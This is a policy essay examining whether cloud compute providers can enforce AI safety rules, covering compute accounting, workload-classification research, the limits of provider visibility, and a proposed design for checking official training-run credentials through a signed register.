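# Can Compute Providers Enforce AI Safety Duties They Cannot Evaluate?

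## What a compute provider would be asked to check

Training an advanced AI model takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute, and most developers get theirs from a cloud company. A compute provider is any company that supplies compute at large scale, either to outside customers, as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud do, or to its own AI teams. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed that governments enforce safety rules by having these companies deny compute to any AI developer that has not met its safety duties. Lawyers call such a company a gatekeeper, because it can prevent someone else's violation by withholding a service the violator needs. But a gatekeeper has to know when to withhold the service, and running data centers does not make a cloud company especially skilled at judging whether an AI model is dangerous.

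Suppose a developer asks to rent 30,000 high-end AI chips from a compute provider for 100 days. It wants to train a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable existing ones. The law in their country forbids anyone to supply compute for a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations unless the developer has met its safety duties, and this order comes to slightly more than that. The law doesn't specify how the provider should find out whether the developer has met them. These numbers are invented but plausible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls compute use large-scale when it takes thousands of high-end chips several months, and Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes 10²⁶ operations as the standard threshold for extra scrutiny.

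### Who knows what

The developer knows the most about the proposed model, because it has the training code, the data, the test results and the private worries of its staff. The provider knows who signed the contract, who pays the bill, which machines it handed over and roughly how heavily they are being used. The regulator knows what the other two tell it, plus whatever it has the power and staff to find out. In practice, it often relies on the developer's own reports, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that these may become less reliable as the incentive to obscure the results grows.

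Regulators look to the provider even though it is not the best-informed of the three. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the legal research group LawAI, gives three reasons. Three cloud companies run the infrastructure that most developers use, so regulators have few firms to deal with. Providers charge by usage, so they already measure what each customer consumes. And they can cut a customer off immediately, whereas a restriction on chip sales takes time to have an effect. The provider would also have few customers to watch. Belfield thought in 2025 that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

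All this depends on the developer needing a large cluster that another company owns. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that newer training methods could let developers spread a frontier-scale run across scattered hardware. Some developers own their data centers or have close ties to the company that does, and Google is both a cloud provider and a model developer. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to compute that a company supplies to itself, so that no company could avoid the rules by calling the work internal. The example assumes two separate companies, which is the easy case because the provider has no stake of its own in the model.

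### Safety cases, evaluations and credentials

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The developer in the example might argue that its model will not give an amateur meaningful help in making a biological weapon, because the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge and because filters will catch the dangerous requests. A reader has to judge whether each reason is adequately supported and also whether the argument has left something out, which is usually harder.

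One kind of support is an evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, testers might give the model a simulated company network and count how often it breaks in. A low score could mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers did a poor job of drawing it out. Developers run many of these tests themselves, while independent experts run third-party evaluations.

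A credential is a licence, approval or certificate recording that an authorized body, the issuer, has found a safety duty met. The issuer may be the regulator or someone the regulator appoints. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a licence for very large training runs, which an authority would grant to a developer that had passed an audit. The licence would expire unless the authority renewed it. Someone can check such a licence without having read the audit.

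When the developer places its order, the model does not exist yet, so nobody can evaluate it. Proposals do not always address this problem. A duty that applies before training can only concern things like the developer's plans, security, procedures and record with earlier models. Evidence about the new model arrives later, when the chips are already running. A credential for this order would therefore have to be either a permission based on a plan or one that the issuer renews at intervals as results come in. In the second case, the provider might have to stop a run that it had lawfully started.

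### The four roles

Most discussion of what providers could do goes back to four roles that Heim and colleagues gave them in 2024, which *Beyond Training* (2026) restates. As a securer, the provider protects the model and data from theft and attack. As a record keeper, it keeps records of who used how much compute, so that officials can follow trends and trace responsibility after an accident. As a verifier, it checks the customer's identity and activities against what the customer has reported. As an enforcer, it restricts or withdraws compute from customers who break the rules.

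In securing and record keeping, a provider would do little beyond what it already does for business reasons. As a verifier or enforcer, it would start to police its customers, and Heim and colleagues' examples of both roles include licences. A verifier might confirm that a deployed frontier system has an adequate licence or certification. An enforcer might cut off customers who lack a developer's licence, or refuse to deploy an unlicensed model. The most basic regulation Heim and colleagues describe is nearly the same as the law in the example. It could require a provider to withhold compute for a run above a threshold until the developer proves that it has taken the required steps, such as notifying the government or obtaining approval.

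They also describe a check that involves no licence. The developer tells the provider how it plans to use the machines, for example to train several small models instead of one large one. The provider compares this plan with actual usage and flags any mismatch for investigation, without having to judge whether any of the models are safe.

Elsewhere, though, the same paper says providers could check whether a customer applies "mandated or adequate risk practices". A provider can read the rules to find out whether a practice is mandated, but somebody has to judge whether it is adequate.

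### Four questions that are easy to run together

That slide is common in the literature. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes a single know-your-customer procedure, like the vetting banks do when someone opens an account, in which providers verify a customer's identity, document its intended AI projects and obtain "confirmation of compliance with safety regulations". The first two items are ordinary vetting, but the third could mean glancing at a certificate or auditing a laboratory. The provider might have to answer four separate questions about the 30,000-chip order.

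**Who is the customer?** The provider needs to know which legal entity is renting the chips, who controls it and whether it appears on any list of prohibited parties. Shell companies can make this laborious, but companies in other industries do it every day. Heim and colleagues think these checks are likely feasible for large customers if the process is rigorous enough.

**How much compute is it using?** Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, observe that providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. The order is for 30,000 chips × 2,400 hours, or 72 million chip-hours. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on this job (an assumed figure), the total is

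72,000,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations,

just over the line. The sum covers only what this provider supplies. A developer that split the run between two providers could stay under the threshold with each, which is why Heim and colleagues want providers to standardize and pool their reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that neither the EU, the US nor the UK has established an independent technical means of verifying the training compute that developers report.

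**Does it hold an approval?** The provider must find out whether a credential issued by someone else is genuine and current, and whether it covers this customer and this work. Checking coverage can be fiddly, because the licence may name the parent company while a subsidiary rents the chips, or it may permit a run only half the size of the one planned. It also matters whether the licence is granted to a company or for a particular model. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as highly feasible, but say a provider cannot currently act against a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Still, these difficulties are clerical, and a well-designed licence could remove most of them.

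**Is the system safe?** Here the provider has to judge for itself whether the safety case holds up and whether the evaluations show what the developer claims. This is where the competence gap begins, which is the difference between what a checker is asked to judge and what it has the access and skill to judge. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider cannot currently verify even that a customer ran a given evaluation unless it has direct access to the customer's code and data. Even with access to all the developer's files, the provider would still need people who could tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

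*Mapping AI Policy* makes much the same distinction about enforcement in general. According to the paper, it is relatively easy to verify whether a company has submitted a model for review, but harder to verify whether its internal safety practices match its public commitments. A law that requires providers to refuse developers who "have not met their safety duties" does not specify which of these they must check, and a provider facing a penalty for guessing wrong would need to know.

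### What the law requires now

No jurisdiction in the fullest recent comparison requires a compute provider to check for a safety approval, let alone judge whether a system is safe. That comparison, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, covers the EU, six US state bills and some voluntary commitments up to June 2026. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act put their duties on frontier developers alone. Illinois's S.B. 315, newly approved at the time, also regulates third-party evaluators. In the EU AI Act, "providers" means the companies that provide models, and CSIS reports that EU legislators never considered extending the obligations to compute providers. The bill that came closest was California's S.B. 1047, which would have put know-your-customer duties on the operators of computing clusters.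 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

At the federal level in the US, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 asked cloud companies only to report on large clusters and foreign customers' training runs, and President Trump repealed it in January 2025. *Mapping AI Policy* lists the status of identity checks by cloud providers as "in flux" and of licences for training runs as "speculative". The government actively pursues identity checks and licensing only in export control. A January 2026 chip-export rule in the Federal Register makes know-your-customer screening against unauthorized remote users a condition of certain sales to China. A further rule, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) dates to November 19, 2026, requires licences for advanced chips going to data centers that rent large amounts of compute to companies based in China and certain other countries. Those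 licences depend on where the customer has its headquarters and do not certify that its models are safe.

Congress may yet change this. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would go less far. It would give the government access to frontier models without requiring its approval before release, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. The blocking power would at least create an official decision for a provider to consult, although a provider would learn less from a list of forbidden models than from a certificate that somebody has examined a model and found it acceptable.

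### Four positions

There are four positions on what the law should require the provider to do with the 30,000-chip order. The narrowest duty is a credential check, in which the provider confirms that the developer's approval is genuine, current and covers the work, without reconsidering the decision to grant it. Under substantive review, the provider would examine the safety evidence and decide for itself whether it is adequate before supplying anything. A compromise adds a red-flag duty to the credential check, so the provider must also question, report or refuse when specified warning signs appear, such as usage far above what the approval allows. The fourth position gives providers no role and has the regulator enforce the safety duties against the developer directly.

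## What a provider can see, and what judging a safety case takes

Under three of the four positions, the provider has to check something, and it can check only what it can see. It can see a lot about the customer and the machines but almost nothing about the model.

### The provider's records

The provider in the example starts with what the developer told it when opening an account, such as a legal name, a billing address and payment details. Later it learns when the developer's staff log in and from which internet addresses. Heim and colleagues, who reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers, note that a customer can fake much of this. Billing records are far harder to falsify because the provider generates them itself. They show which chips the developer rented, how many and for how long.

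The provider also monitors its machines to keep them working. It measures how much power the cluster draws, how much data passes between the machines, and how much traffic enters and leaves the cluster. Traffic in and out of the cluster can indicate whether computers elsewhere are taking part in the same job. Some providers also record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. A customer can distort these readings by changing how its program runs, though this would probably slow the program down. Providers do not normally collect the code, the training data or the settings of the run, and have designed their services so that they can't.

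### Counting operations

Compute accounting turns these records into a number of operations. The simplest method needs little more than the invoice:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed the job achieves

The provider knows the first two terms exactly and can look up the third. It has to assume the fourth, the utilization, and that assumption can decide whether an order exceeds the legal limit. The earlier calculation put the 30,000-chip order just above the limit of 10²⁶ operations by assuming that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. In an example from Heim and colleagues, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilization, or roughly 2.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second from each chip. At that rate, the developer's order comes to 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations, little more than half the limit. A regulator could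 settle the matter by fixing the rate that providers must assume, or by writing the threshold in chip-hours for each type of chip.

The provider could also measure computation instead of assuming a figure. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they execute, and memory traffic and power draw give rougher indications. But even a measured total is only an upper limit on the computation used in the run that matters, because the provider cannot tell which operations went into that run and which went into failed attempts or side projects.

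Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate how fast a customer is computing, as well as how much computing it does in total. Then, if a developer moved a run from one provider to the next to stay below the limit, each provider would still see a customer computing at a frontier rate.

### Telling training from other work

A provider cannot tell from a total whether the chips trained one large model, trained twenty small ones or answered questions from the public. Workload classification is meant to distinguish these uses, and Heim and colleagues describe how a provider might do it. The provider first lists the few hardware set-ups it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. It runs or simulates various jobs on each set-up and records the readings, then uses them to set thresholds or train a machine-learning classifier to sort new jobs into categories. When a customer rents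 one of the set-ups, the provider compares the customer's stated plan with the resulting classification and follows up doubtful cases. In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to stand out because it would keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, pass data between them in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet.

Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 result in which classifiers reached 95% accuracy on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a collection of readings from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. They doubted that such results would carry over to commercial clusters. Researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, so the software and data were probably more uniform than in real use, and they had tried only a few types and sizes of machine. The classifiers also had to tell apart AI jobs with ten different model architectures, which is a different task from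 spotting a large training run, let alone an unlicensed one. Even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Newer experiments get better results on a more relevant question, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) comes closest to the provider's situation. Rahman and Tajdari read nine standard counters, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second on nine models of Nvidia chip. Over 1,404 runs, their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, but it did worse when they disguised the training as other work. Training spread over several chips was harder to hide than training on one, because the traffic between chips is an extra clue. This is encouraging for monitoring large clusters, though no machine in the experiment had more than eight chips.

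Other researchers have measured the electricity from outside, so they don't have to trust readings that pass through the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single chip and correctly distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work 97% of the time. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe to compare a chip's current with earlier recordings of the work its operator had declared. The method detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, again on one chip and with a small model.

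A third study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), used the power draw of a whole facility. Its method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only in simulation. The method relies on the rhythm of training, in which bursts of calculation alternate with pauses for communication, and other jobs with a similar rhythm also trigger it.

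None of these experiments used a real cluster close to the size of the developer's order, but they make it plausible that a provider could recognize a frontier training run, particularly one that nobody is trying to hide. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, however, training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they converge. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model learns from its own scored attempts at a task, and producing those attempts is a form of inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) classifies it as inference in a scheme for logging how AI companies use their compute.

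### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose providers have set aside the licensed training runs by looking up the licences, and 10 of the remaining 1,000 large workloads are unlicensed training runs. The classifier catches 95% of the unlicensed runs (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the other workloads (its specificity).

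- Correct flags: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False flags: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5
- Share of flags that are correct: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 49.5) ≈ 16%

Rahman and Tajdari report a sensitivity of 98.9% and a specificity of 96.94%, which would raise the share of correct flags in the example to about 25%. The share was above 97% in their own data, but that was because more than half of the runs were training. The classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about one legitimate workload in 1,000 for nine in ten flags in the example to be correct.

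False flags would hardly matter if a flag led only to a phone call. One person could make 59 calls in a week, and if only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, as Belfield thought, the provider could call them all. False flags would matter a lot if the provider had to cut off everyone the classifier flagged, because about 50 of the 59 would have done nothing wrong.

A correct flag shows only that someone is training a model without a licence. A dangerous model and a harmless one of the same size could produce nearly the same power and traffic readings, so someone has to examine the safety evidence to tell them apart.

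### Reviewing a safety case

Suppose the training run is over and a reviewer has to decide whether to believe the developer's argument about biological weapons, which relies on gaps in the model's knowledge and on filters. This invented case is much shorter than a real one would be, but it shows what the reviewer's work involves.

| What the reviewer must decide | What that takes | Does the provider have it? |
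|---|---|---|
| What counts as meaningful help | Biologists who know where amateurs get stuck | No |
| Whether the results belong to this model | Access to the model, and records of which version the testers used | No. It stores the files but normally cannot read them |
| Whether a low score shows a lack of ability | The test questions and methods, and people who could design a harder test | No access. A few providers may have the people |
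| Whether the filters would hold | Details of the filters, records of attempts to defeat them, and people skilled at such attempts | No |
| What the argument leaves out | Independent specialists with the time and freedom to raise new objections | Mostly no, but it knows how well its own data center is protected |

The first decision, before any testing, is what to measure. Amateurs already have textbooks and search engines, so the reviewer has to ask how much the model adds. If amateurs mostly fail at the laboratory bench, a written test of theory may measure the wrong thing even if the developer ran it carefully, and only someone who knows laboratory work is likely to notice.

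The reviewer then has to interpret the scores. A model that refuses every question about pathogens will score zero on a test of what it knows about them, so the reviewer needs to know whether the testers switched off the refusals first, how many attempts they allowed and whether the model could use outside tools. The reviewer has to rely on tests rather than look inside the model for dangerous knowledge because, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, current techniques for understanding the inner workings of frontier systems are not good enough to verify them reliably to outsiders.

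The hardest part of judging a safety case is noticing what the developer has not discussed. The argument about filters assumes that everyone reaches the model through the developer's service. If someone steals the model's files, they can run it without the filters. A safety case might leave out theft and still be convincing on every point it covers.

Theft is also the one subject the provider may know more about than the reviewer, because the provider guards the building, hardware and network. Heim and colleagues think a careful customer of a security-conscious provider is likely safe from most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not from state-backed hackers. A provider could give useful evidence on this part of the safety case without being able to judge the rest.

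### Encryption and contracts

The provider's ignorance of the model is largely deliberate, because customers want it that way. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption for the data that customers store with them. Amazon and Microsoft customers can keep the keys themselves, in which case the provider cannot read the stored data. But a chip ordinarily has to decrypt data before it can compute with it. All three companies therefore also sell confidential computing, which protects the data during computation by using a sealed-off part of the hardware that the provider's staff cannot look into.

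Contracts are a second limit on what providers can see. Amazon promises not to access customer content without the customer's consent, and to disclose it only when the law requires. Microsoft denies its staff access by default. Google's terms are looser and let it process customer data to provide, secure and monitor its services.

A government could order providers to inspect customers' data. Lu argues that in the United States this might amount to an unconstitutional search, and that forcing a provider to build decryption tools would probably be compelled speech. Courts have not settled whether customers have a reasonable expectation of privacy in data they keep in the cloud. Lu sees much less difficulty in making providers report objective measurements, such as how much processing power a customer used and for how long, than in demanding subjective assessments or the customer's data.

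The US came close to making such a demand. In January 2024 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have required providers to report foreign customers' training runs for large models with capabilities useful in cyberattacks. Lu points out that the draft did not specify how anyone would determine those capabilities. A provider could have supplied the customer's name and the size of the run, but would have had little basis for judging what the finished model could do.

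### What confidential computing could prove

Confidential computing hides the developer's work from the provider, but it can also help the developer prove things about that work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an arrangement in which a developer supplies a private model and an evaluator supplies private test questions. They agree on a program that will put the questions to the model, and both may inspect the program beforehand. The sealed hardware runs it, and neither side learns anything about the other's material except the final result. If the hardware also signs a record of what it ran, a provider that took no part could confirm which test ran on which model and what the result was.

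Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated this use of the technique in commercial operation. The UN board thinks the technique is unlikely to withstand every kind of attack by a state.

Even if it worked perfectly, and the provider received proof that the developer's model had answered only 4% of the questions on a virology test correctly, the provider would know only that the developer had not made up the figure. It could not tell whether the questions covered the steps at which amateurs fail, whether the low score came from refusals, or whether the developer had run other tests and not disclosed them. More generally, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that even robust proof that a model scores below some level on a risk evaluation leaves open whether such a score deals with the risk.

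If the law named the test and the pass mark in advance, the provider would only have to compare two numbers, which it could do. But whoever chose the test and the mark would be making the safety judgment, and the provider would be carrying out another clerical check.

### Lack of access and lack of skill

Confidential computing is one remedy for lack of access. Others are contract terms that permit inspection, a legal power to demand documents, and better records. Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies log all the compute they use and, for research work, record who owned each job, when it ran, on which chips, and with what code and datasets. A third-party auditor would verify the results. These logs would contain the details that a provider does not normally collect.

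They would not make the judgments easy, though. Under the same scheme, somebody has to decide whether each job helps to make AI more capable. Dean and Larsen would have both AI and humans classify the jobs, and they admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is surely no easier than classifying research jobs this way.

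Lack of skill needs a different remedy, such as hiring biologists and testers, as some providers that build frontier models may already have done, or paying outside specialists, whose own reliability is uncertain. But specialists without access can comment only on the document the developer chooses to hand over. They could point out that it does not cover theft, but they could not check whether the testers had turned off the model's refusals.

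The provider in the example lacks both access to the evidence and the expertise to judge it, so a law that supplied only one would achieve little. A right of inspection alone would give it files that nobody on its staff could interpret, and experts without that right would see only encrypted data. Unless the provider had both, its refusal to supply the chips would show only that it had not understood the evidence.

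## The case for checking only an official credential

With a credential check, the provider does not have to judge the developer itself. An issuer with the necessary access and skill examines the developer and records a decision. The provider looks up that decision and supplies or withholds the chips accordingly.

### Why someone else should judge

A government could give every provider a right of inspection and make it hire biologists and testers, but each provider would then need its own team to examine the same few developers, whereas a regulator needs only one. The developer would also have to disclose its secrets to every company that rents it chips, including rivals such as Google. Under substantive review, Google might have to read a competitor's most sensitive documents and then decide whether the competitor may train its next model, and few people would trust a refusal even if Google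 had good reasons for it.

A regulator also has to answer for its decisions, since developers can appeal a refusal and legislators can question the officials responsible. A cloud company that turns a customer away normally owes the public no explanation, and because three companies run most of the infrastructure, their private opinions could determine who gets to build frontier AI. If they disagreed, a developer could take the same documents from one provider to the next until one accepted them. An official credential would prevent this because every provider would rely on the same decision.

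A compute provider can prevent an illegal training run by refusing service, whereas a regulator that fines the developer afterward acts once the model already exists. Egan and Heim call the provider a "natural checkpoint" for rules that apply above a compute threshold. They point out that a provider can shut off rented compute at any stage, while nobody can recall a chip after exporting it. Heim and colleagues compare the provider's role to that of airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and deny boarding for specified violations. Gate staff are not expected to investigate passengers themselves.

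### The proposals

*Governing AI* (Microsoft, 2023) proposed that a new government agency license both the most capable models and the data centers where developers build and run them. The requirements for models might include advance notice of large training runs, risk assessments, testing by internal and outside experts, and several checkpoints along the way. Data center operators would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and perhaps comply with export controls. Developers would have to "know the cloud" they use, and operators would check their customers. Microsoft suggested that these customer checks could help reassure regulators that developers hold "all appropriate licenses".

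That wording leaves open whether an operator must refuse a customer who has no licence. Heim and colleagues are clearer, describing a basic rule that would make providers withhold compute until the developer proves that it has "taken appropriate regulatory steps". Providers might also pause a run that "exceeds the limit permitted by present approvals", and developers might have to show government approval before putting a model on the market. In each case, the provider acts on a decision somebody else has made.

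A law that required only a credential check would be narrower than either of these proposals. Heim and colleagues also want providers to verify what customers do with the machines, and Microsoft also suggests reporting any use of compute that looks like a large training run.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who wrote the foreword to the 2023 paper, has since emphasized other things. In written Senate testimony, he asked for faster energy permits and more open government data (The Star, *Microsoft to urge senators to speed permitting for AI*, 2025). In July 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that "the government doesn't have the tools it needs", but also urged it not to be heavy-handed. That October he called for independent government bodies to evaluate new AI technology (ITPro, *Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules*), and he wanted this to be mandatory before release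 (Leong, *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI*, 2026). Neither article mentions licensed data centers. Smith evidently still wants an outside body to evaluate AI, but these reports do not show whether he still wants cloud companies to enforce its judgments.

American providers currently have no such judgment to enforce. Fortune reports that a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary review of new models before release and explicitly avoided formal licensing.

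### What the credential contains

Heim and colleagues offer a conceptual model rather than a finished policy. They say the remaining work includes setting formal rules on who may use compute at what scale, and creating formal channels between providers and regulators. The design below is one way to fill in those details, using invented numbers and the 30,000-chip order.

A provider must know which orders need a credential before it can check one. Microsoft favored starting with a compute threshold and soon replacing it with one based on a model's capabilities. Capabilities may be a better guide to danger, but a provider cannot use them to decide, before training, whether to ask for a credential. It needs a threshold it can compare with the order form. At the rate assumed earlier, 10²⁶ operations comes to about 69 million chip-hours. If the regulator publishes the chip-hour threshold for each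 type of chip, the provider can see that an order for 72 million chip-hours needs a credential.

The issuer might grant the developer this one:

| Entry | In the example | What the provider can settle with it |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The developer and one named subsidiary | Whether this customer may use the credential |
| Work | One training run, with a reference number | Which order the approval covers |
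| Compute ceiling | 75 million chip-hours on a named type of chip | How much to supply |
| Sites | Two named data centers | Where the run may take place |
| Dates | 120 days from the start of the run | When the approval ends |
| Condition | The issuer releases the second half of the chip-hours after reviewing interim tests | Whether to continue past the halfway point |

The issuer has to write any condition so that someone without expertise can check it. If the second half of the run depended on "satisfactory" test results, the provider would have to judge the evidence. But if the issuer reviews the results and updates its own records, the provider only has to check whether the records have changed. A duty to maintain "adequate" security can't be handled this way unless the issuer assesses the security. Such a duty should bind the developer but not be on the provider's checklist.

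### Checking the register

The issuer keeps an electronic register of the credentials it has granted. When the developer places an order, the provider submits the credential number, the developer's legal name, the number and type of chips, the site and the dates. The register returns a digitally signed, timestamped yes or no, which the provider files as proof that it checked. The provider never sees the developer's application, which matters if the two companies are competitors.

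Someone who copied the credential number and the developer's name could still pass this check. The issuer can prevent that by giving each holder a secret digital key. The provider creates a one-time message that names the account and the cluster, and the developer signs it with the key. The register confirms the signature and then accepts the credential only for that account and cluster, unless the issuer approves a change. A paper certificate would be much easier to abuse, as forged licences for radioactive materials have shown.

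The developer could also use a genuine credential twice. If it ordered 72 million chip-hours from each of two providers, each order would be within the ceiling, but the total would be almost double the ceiling. The register therefore has to keep a balance of the chip-hours remaining and deduct what each provider has agreed to supply.

A developer with no credential could avoid the register by splitting its training run into orders below the threshold. To counter this, the law could require a credential to rent any cluster big enough to train a frontier model in a few months, however short the rental. This follows Heim and colleagues' idea of watching the rate of computation.

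### Suspensions, outages and delays

The run uses 720,000 chip-hours a day, so the first half of the allowance will last 52 days. On day 45 the issuer finishes reviewing the interim tests and releases the second half, and the run continues without a break.

Suppose that on day 70 the issuer discovers that the developer withheld a bad test result, and suspends the credential. The issuer should notify every provider with an account linked to that credential. Providers should also query the register daily, in case a notice doesn't arrive. The notice has to specify what the provider must do and by when, because declining new orders is very different from cutting off the account. Heim and colleagues mention intermediate measures, such as turning off a single workload or reducing the customer's compute. In this example a pause would be enough, because the developer can save a checkpoint (a copy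 of the partly trained model) and resume if it wins its appeal. The provider must verify that the notice is genuine, or a rival could stop the run with a forged one.

Proposals before American lawmakers differ greatly on who could order a suspension. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would allow only a federal judge to suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request and on evidence of an imminent catastrophe, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would let a new federal department itself order companies to disconnect, modify or disable dangerous systems, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A provider could comply with either kind of order if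 it came through a single official channel. A judge would probably act more slowly than the department, but would also be less likely to suspend a model wrongly. Wrongful suspensions are expensive. In June 2026, export-control restrictions led Anthropic to halt access to two of its models for nearly three weeks. A pause of that length would leave the 30,000 chips idle for almost a fifth of the 100-day order.

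The register will sometimes fail. A new order can wait until it is working again, since delaying the start of training by a day costs little. Stopping a run already in progress costs much more, about $1.44 million a day in the example at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The provider should therefore continue an existing run based on the last valid answer, but only for a fixed period, say 72 hours, after which it must get confirmation another way or pause the run. An outage should never cancel a suspension that the provider already knows about, because a suspended developer would then benefit from an attack on the register.

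Runs also fall behind schedule. Suppose hardware faults slow this one by a tenth, so that it needs 111 days instead of 100. It will use 80 million chip-hours, because rented chips count even when idle, and it will reach the ceiling of 75 million on day 105. The provider can warn the developer and the issuer on day 94, when the run has used 90% of its allowance. That leaves the issuer about ten days to decide on an extension.

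If the issuer fails to reply, someone still has to decide whether the chips keep running. Stopping them by default could let an understaffed regulator halt a lawful run just by failing to answer, while letting them run indefinitely would make the ceiling meaningless. A reasonable compromise is to give a developer that applied on time one automatic extension of a few days, then pause the run if the issuer still hasn't replied.

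### The safe harbor

A provider that has followed these steps should have a safe harbor, so that a court cannot later expect more of it. If the model turned out to be dangerous, neither the government nor the victims could hold the provider liable for trusting the credential. If the provider stopped the run on an official order, the developer could not sue it for breach of contract.

The first protection keeps the duty narrow. Without it, a cautious provider's legal department would insist on a substantive review of safety cases even if the statute didn't require one, because a court might decide that a careful company would have looked further.

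To keep this protection, the provider would have to query the register at the required times, keep the signed answers, report chip-hours accurately and obey suspensions. It would lose the protection if it supplied chips after the register returned a "no", falsified its figures or actually knew that the developer had obtained the credential by fraud. The data-center licences Microsoft has proposed would add another penalty, since a regulator could revoke the licence of an operator that skipped its checks.

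The arrangement is weakest when the provider and the developer belong to the same company, because the company is checking its own credential. Heim and colleagues think such companies have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting, and would add outside scrutiny for them. The issuer would have to audit their chip-hour reports rather than trust them.

### Licensing a company, a run or a model

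The sample credential covers a single training run. A government could instead license the developer as a company, or certify each finished model.

A **developer licence** is the easiest to check. The issuer examines the company's security, procedures, staff and record, and the provider confirms that the customer is on the list of licence holders. One licence could cover years of work, so research wouldn't have to wait for paperwork. But the issuer might know nothing about the company's next model. If a well-run company placed the 30,000-chip order for a reckless new project, the provider would have to fill it.

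A **per-run approval** deals with that project because the issuer sees the plan and sets the ceiling. It does not establish that the finished model will match the plan. It also does not cover what the developer may do afterwards, such as giving the model new tools or training it further with too little compute to need another approval.

A **per-model certificate** is the only one of the three that rests on tests of the finished system. It comes too late to prevent dangers during training, such as theft of a half-finished model or risky use of it inside the company. It is also the hardest for a provider to match to a customer's workload, since the provider cannot normally tell which model the customer is running. Confidential computing might one day let the provider compare a digital fingerprint of the model's files with the certificate. Even then, any change to the files would change the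 fingerprint, so the issuer would have to decide which updates need a new certificate.

The Sanders–Casar bill combines the types by requiring companies to get government authorization to develop or distribute advanced models, and also approval for each model before deployment. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats won both houses that November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear.

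For the order in the example, a developer licence and a per-run approval would be most useful together, because a provider can check both before it switches on the chips. A model certificate would matter later, when the developer wanted machines to run the finished model for the public.

### Objections and replies

A credential can be out of date. If the issuer licensed a company in January and everyone who ran its safety work left in June, the provider would still get a "yes" from the register. Defenders can answer that the developer should have to report such changes, that licences should expire quickly, and that the issuer can suspend them at any time. They can add that a provider's own review would go out of date just as fast. These are good replies to anyone who prefers substantive review, but the system would still respond only as quickly as the issuer. If the issuer took 30 days to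 learn of a problem, the developer would use another 21.6 million chip-hours in that time.

A credential can also be too broad. A licence for "AI research and development" would cover nearly anything the developer might do with 30,000 chips. Licences could be narrower, but research plans change, and each change could require an amendment. A competent issuer could probably keep up, since there may be only a handful of frontier runs a year. It could not keep up if the law required per-run approval for thousands of ordinary projects, so the threshold has to stay high.

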